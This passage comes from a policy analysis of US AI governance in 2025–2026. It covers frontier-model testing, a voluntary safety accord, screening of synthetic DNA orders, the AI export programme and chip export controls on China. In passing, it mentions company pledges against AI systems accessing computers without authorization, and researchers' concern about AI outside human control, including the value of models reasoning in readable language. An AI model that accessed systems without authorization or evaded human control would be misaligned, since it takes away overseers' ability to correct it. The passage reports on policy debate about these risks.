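Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Keeping cyber benchmarks secret makes sense because a published test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons hardly apply to the definition of a covered model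 or the criteria for trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how the government has used the process on particular models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's institute would not get the two companies' new models. On 1 December, however, the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's help.

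### Extension or departure

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how new the June order is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, and a note on Mondaq called it "a notable departure". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum signed days later as a turn to a more "custodial stance". PPC Land goes further, arguing that the order revives the logic of the Biden review that Trump had abolished. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) sees more continuity, since CAISI's pre-release testing began under Biden and the new process may build on it.

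The three approaches differ in what they require and who is in charge:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Report large training runs and safety test results | None | None |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | NSA decides which models are covered |
| Risks | National security and public safety broadly | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosives | Cyber, in the benchmarks |
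| Timing of government tests | Not fixed | Not fixed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

Like the plan, the June order does not compel developers to have their models tested. The plan had already called for the government to test frontier models with their developers' consent, so "first direct engagement" overstates the change. The order differs from the plan in its timing and in moving testing from a civilian centre towards the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan objected to that move, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put it there.

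The order's benchmarks are also narrower in scope than the plan. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not reach a purely cyber threshold. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, and the unpublished framework may define risk more broadly.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed an accord that shifts some of the checking to the companies. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The companies also promised protections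 against AI systems accessing computers without authorization, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Until then, each company chooses and pays an auditor who reports to its board, and the public may learn nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published ten days later, argued that people should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs rather than having to trust institutions.

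On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which here does not mean AI that surpasses humans. The "AI" in CAISI's name stands for the term being replaced.

### An order for synthetic DNA

Biosecurity is the only area where the plan calls for an enforced requirement, though it applies to scientists, not AI developers. The plan warns that AI could help malicious people design or make harmful pathogens. They would still need physical material, so one way to stop them is through the companies that make DNA and RNA to order.

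Suppose a university biologist with a federal grant orders a gene from one of these companies. The company first screens the order, using software to compare the gene, stretch by stretch, with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go into production. If this one does match, the company verifies the customer by checking that the biologist works at the university and has a plausible reason to want the gene, such as vaccine research. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company should refuse the order and report it.

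Biden's OSTP set out these steps in a 2024 framework. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy from suppliers that attest to screening orders, reporting suspicious ones, keeping records and protecting their data. The framework set the length of sequence to check at 200 bases at first and 50 from October 2026, because checking shorter stretches makes it harder to slip a dangerous fragment through.

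The attestation is the supplier's own statement, so in the biologist's case the university can rely on it even if the supplier's software is out of date or nobody follows up its warnings. The plan's first change is to replace voluntary attestation with "enforcement mechanisms". It doesn't specify them, but inspectors could, for example, audit suppliers or send them test orders, and agencies could withhold grants from universities that buy elsewhere.

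The second change would have OSTP bring companies and agencies together to build a way to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Without one, a customer turned away by one company can go to another that doesn't know about the refusal. Sharing this data is difficult because companies guard their customers' research plans, and a mistaken warning could follow an honest scientist from supplier to supplier.

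Trump had already called for enforcement in an order of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research, best known for halting funding for some dangerous experiments on pathogens. The order gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the 2024 framework and make screening verifiable. That deadline fell 11 days after the plan came out. Institutions that broke the order's terms could lose their funding and be barred from federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

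By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found neither a replacement framework with the new enforcement nor a system for sharing customer data. It acknowledged that some work may not be public. That could be true of the data sharing, but probably not of the framework, because every grant recipient would need to know the rules to follow them.

Even if fully enforced, the rule would cover only buyers with federal research money. A private company or individual without it could still use a supplier that does no screening. Closing that gap requires an act of Congress, and an earlier attempt, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, did not pass. Foreign suppliers are a further problem. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had asked in its public comment for the United States to lead on screening abroad. The plan supports international adoption of screening, but only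 as the tools and enforcement mature.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also welcomed the biological testing of frontier models and called its inclusion in the plan critical. It noted that most frontier systems are language models, whose biological risks differ from those of specialised models trained on biological data. Tests of whether a chatbot can coach a novice therefore reveal little about the risks of a tool that designs proteins for an expert.

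### What safety researchers welcomed and missed

Many safety researchers liked the plan more than they had expected to, given its talk of a race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies and governments over safety, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good" and judged the proposals far better than the rhetoric. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) praised the national security evaluations, the interpretability research and the preparation for incidents, which makes the country more resilient without directly burdening developers. He cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Withers, at CNAS, hoped the plan would help CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt for months, to recruit.

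Their main complaint was about disclosure. Oscar Delaney of IAPS found the plan "relatively light on transparency" from American developers, whose unreleased models may be more capable than anything an adversary has. He suggested legal protection for employees who report imminent risks. Anthropic's July 2025 response praised the testing and research provisions but asked for transparency standards, which the plan omitted. Under these standards, developers would report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, had made a similar case in a 2024 *Time* article with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, before he joined the White House.

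Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made a deeper criticism. They accepted that the United States has good security reasons to want to lead in AI, but argued that the plan plays down a possible "shared competitor", meaning powerful AI systems outside any human's control. If such systems are possible, beating China does not remove the danger, and the two countries may need to agree on limits. As an example, they suggested ensuring that models keep reasoning in human language before they answer, as current ones do, because this lets people read at least some of what a model is working towards. The plan supports research on control, but its diplomacy aims to get allies to adopt American technology and American restrictions, and it proposes no safety talks with China.

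## Exporting American AI and controlling chips

### From rationing chips to selling the stack

The Biden administration had planned to ration advanced AI chips by country. Its AI Diffusion Framework, which came out a week before Biden left office in January 2025, let 18 close allies buy freely and barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 leading chips each up to 2027, though buyers that met American security standards could get more. The framework also required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad.

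In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some version of the country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and a crackdown on smuggling to China. The plan has no tiers. It calls for exporting everything, from hardware to standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and for stricter enforcement against adversaries.

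The plan argues that countries cut off from American AI will come to depend on China's. This is most convincing where China has something comparable to offer, as it did with Huawei's 5G equipment. Chinese companies can combine their open-weight models with cheap infrastructure and state loans, but the argument is less convincing for advanced chips. In Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the strategic logic but note that a shortage of chips keeps China from offering a full stack as advanced as America's. A country that couldn't get Nvidia's best chips in 2026 would probably have had to wait or settle for less, because Huawei had no equal product. Still, customers rarely switch once they have built their systems around one supplier, so the United States has some reason to sell before Chinese production catches up.

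### How the export programme works

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed at the plan's launch, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. In October 2025 the department opened a website and asked for comments. According to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, the department wanted to know which regions should have priority, what federal support would help and how to handle international standards. It didn't call for proposals until April 2026.

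The call invited American companies to form consortia and offer packages covering five layers: AI hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each consortium had to name its target markets, describe its business model, say what federal help it wanted and explain how its package would advance the national interest. Officials first checked that a proposal was complete, then consulted the State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy departments and OSTP as needed. The commerce secretary made the final choice.

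Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's September order on terminology.

All 33 are "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer the full stack. American officials show foreign buyers a menu of the consortia's packages, and buyers can also choose single layers. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and has to supply only the layers that deal needs. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November.

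*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) says that a designated consortium gets priority in talks between governments, faster export licensing and priority referrals for federal financing. None of this guarantees a licence or a loan. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* called the programme's financial resources modest and doubted that the government had enough diplomats and technical staff to strike deals in every market.

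Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33. Suppose a foreign tax ministry wants AI agents to answer taxpayers' letters. Under Salesforce's package:

- **Hardware:** the agents run on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure, so the ministry presumably rents computing and buys no chips.
- **Data and security:** Informatica's software governs the ministry's records, which includes controlling who may use them. This probably covers part of the security layer too.
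- **Models:** the ministry uses Salesforce's own xGen models or another company's.
- **Applications:** it builds and runs the agents on a platform called Agentforce.

None of the 33 packages appears to have led to a foreign sale or federal loan by early December, though they had been listed for less than three weeks. The big chip approvals have come through separate deals between governments. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, while the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their own data-centre spending with investment in the United States. In November the department agreed to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

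### Whether exporters need the help

Winter-Levy and Tawil warned before the deadline that the programme risked mostly taking credit for deals that American companies would close anyway. The first project marketed under it was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already established. The call named no target countries and described its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. Winter-Levy and Tawil proposed that the department publish a list of important countries that might otherwise choose China, and ask each company exactly what is blocking its deal and how federal help would remove the obstacle.

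Salesforce illustrates the difficulty, because it can already find customers abroad. Stan reports that, by the company's account, its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries, though an introduction from an American diplomat might still help it win over a hesitant ministry. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the programme and points out that American companies hold 50.4% of the world semiconductor market and make about three quarters of their sales abroad. These figures can also be used to argue against the programme, since the companies reached that position without it.

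In December 2025 CNAS (2025) had advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver, and concentrating on "swing markets". But Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that deals needing federal support are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business. The on-demand phase partly addresses the critics' concerns because it starts with a buyer and lets a small company join without assembling a full stack, though having a buyer doesn't by itself show that the sale needed Washington's help.

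### Allies' fear of dependence

Foreign governments worry instead that buying the American stack would leave them dependent on Washington. Winter-Levy and Tawil give the example of France's Health Data Hub, which France put on Microsoft's cloud. After years of argument over whether the American government could get at the data, France moved it to a French supplier. They think packages with federal branding will make such disputes worse. GPPi, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), also doubted that companies needed the programme, since their existing sales channels seemed to work mostly well.

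The administration replies that its partners will get a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", in the words of Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director. But a country can own its data centre and still rely on an American company for the model it runs there, and the American government can restrict that model.

The administration placed a temporary export control on Anthropic in June 2026. A letter of 12 June, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The administration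 lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The order may have been justified, but it gave European officials who favour domestic suppliers a strong example of the risk of relying on American ones.

### Chip sales to China

While the White House was finishing a plan that called for stricter export enforcement, the administration was reopening chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden-era limits. Trump's Commerce Department blocked it in April 2025, but nine days before the plan came out in July, the department agreed to license it again. The decision angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

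On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw arithmetic speed. The rule that followed in January 2026 covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced chips, which China still can't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now judges each application case by case, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The seller must show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

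The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the bureau's licensing records on 19 November 2026. They cover 879,868 approved chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent got permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers joined that list only after the bureau approved their licences. The entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They don't show how many chips reached China.

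Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued this more fully, saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthens them abroad (quoted in the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on them, while a ban forces Chinese rivals to innovate.

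Critics across the political spectrum consider this a contradiction. Bonnie Jenkins and The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, argued in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that a country can't claim to be winning a race while handing its competitor the tools to catch up. On the conservative side, Scissors and Wong accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026). Fedasiuk supports exporting American computing power widely, "just not to China", in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026).

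The central disagreement is whether China would let itself stay dependent on American chips. Huang's argument holds only if Chinese companies keep buying them even once Chinese chips are good enough. But in 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that they mean to use American chips to cover a shortage while they build up Huawei. A Chinese developer can also train a better model as soon as the chips are running, while any American leverage would take years to build. The sales could also work against the export programme, because if Alibaba runs its models on H200s, Huawei has more chips left to offer in Malaysia or Brazil.

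### Finding smuggled and rented chips

The plan's main technical idea for enforcement is location verification, which it tells agencies to explore with industry. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but inspectors then have a reason to visit.

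Nvidia has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and on 30 November 2026 it said that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use a tracking tool to verify their chips' location and identity. The government does not appear to have required this of the whole industry. Nvidia made the announcement as Congress was about to question Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating for allegedly routing large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had also become a scandal. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it handled its part of the case "strictly by the book".

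At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door "must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained in a written statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

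CNAS (2025) complained in September 2025 that the understaffed Bureau of Industry and Security mostly punished violations after the fact. The bureau's biggest penalty since then also came years after the violations. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chip-making machines to China without a licence in 2021 and 2022.

Tracking a chip's location also doesn't prevent remote use. A Chinese company could legally rent thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them without moving any across the border. On 16 November 2026, the day it named the export consortia, the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide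 "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. This exemption could be hard to police, because the same kind of chip can rank videos or train a frontier model, and the data centre's operator would have to know which the customer is doing.

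The rule also formally repeals Biden's Diffusion Framework, which the government had never enforced. Yet it brings back country-based licensing on a smaller scale, for five places with a high risk of smuggling. The main rules in force in early December 2026 are:

| Buyer or use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies buying Nvidia's most advanced chips | Barred |
| Chinese companies buying the H200, MI325X and similar chips | Licence, judged case by case |
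| Data centres anywhere renting large volumes of computing to Chinese companies | Licence, judged case by case; recommender systems exempt |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules |
| The UAE government and approved companies | No licence |

The third and fourth rows are hard to reconcile with the argument for exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil see China moving fast to become the default supplier in Southeast Asia and Latin America. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one. This may well reduce smuggling, but it also gives the Malaysian company a reason to consider buying from Huawei.

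### Chip-making parts and pressure on allies

The plan recommends controls on components of chip-making machines because the United States and its allies restrict the major machines but leave many of the parts unrestricted, and a Chinese manufacturer could use those parts to build its own machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems not to have issued such controls by late November 2026, although it has tightened related rules. In August 2025 it ended the right of a few foreign companies to ship chip-making equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence, and said it would grant licences to keep those factories running but not to expand them. A month later it extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The administration then suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

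Controls on components work only if the allies that make them cooperate. The plan calls for allies to adopt matching restrictions and threatens tariffs against those that supply China instead. It also threatens to use the foreign direct product rule against them, which extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. In a case under this rule, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million worth of sensors and car software to Huawei from outside the United States. November's remote-access rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions and worse treatment under export law. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the Megaspeed affair by saying "We do not enforce America's export controls", but he also said that Singapore did not want companies to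 use it to get round them.

The State Department takes a more cooperative approach to allies in Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department added a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related materials among members. Singapore joined at the start and is now one of the five countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips. In the plan, the White House complains that international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to stay in these bodies and argue for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence.
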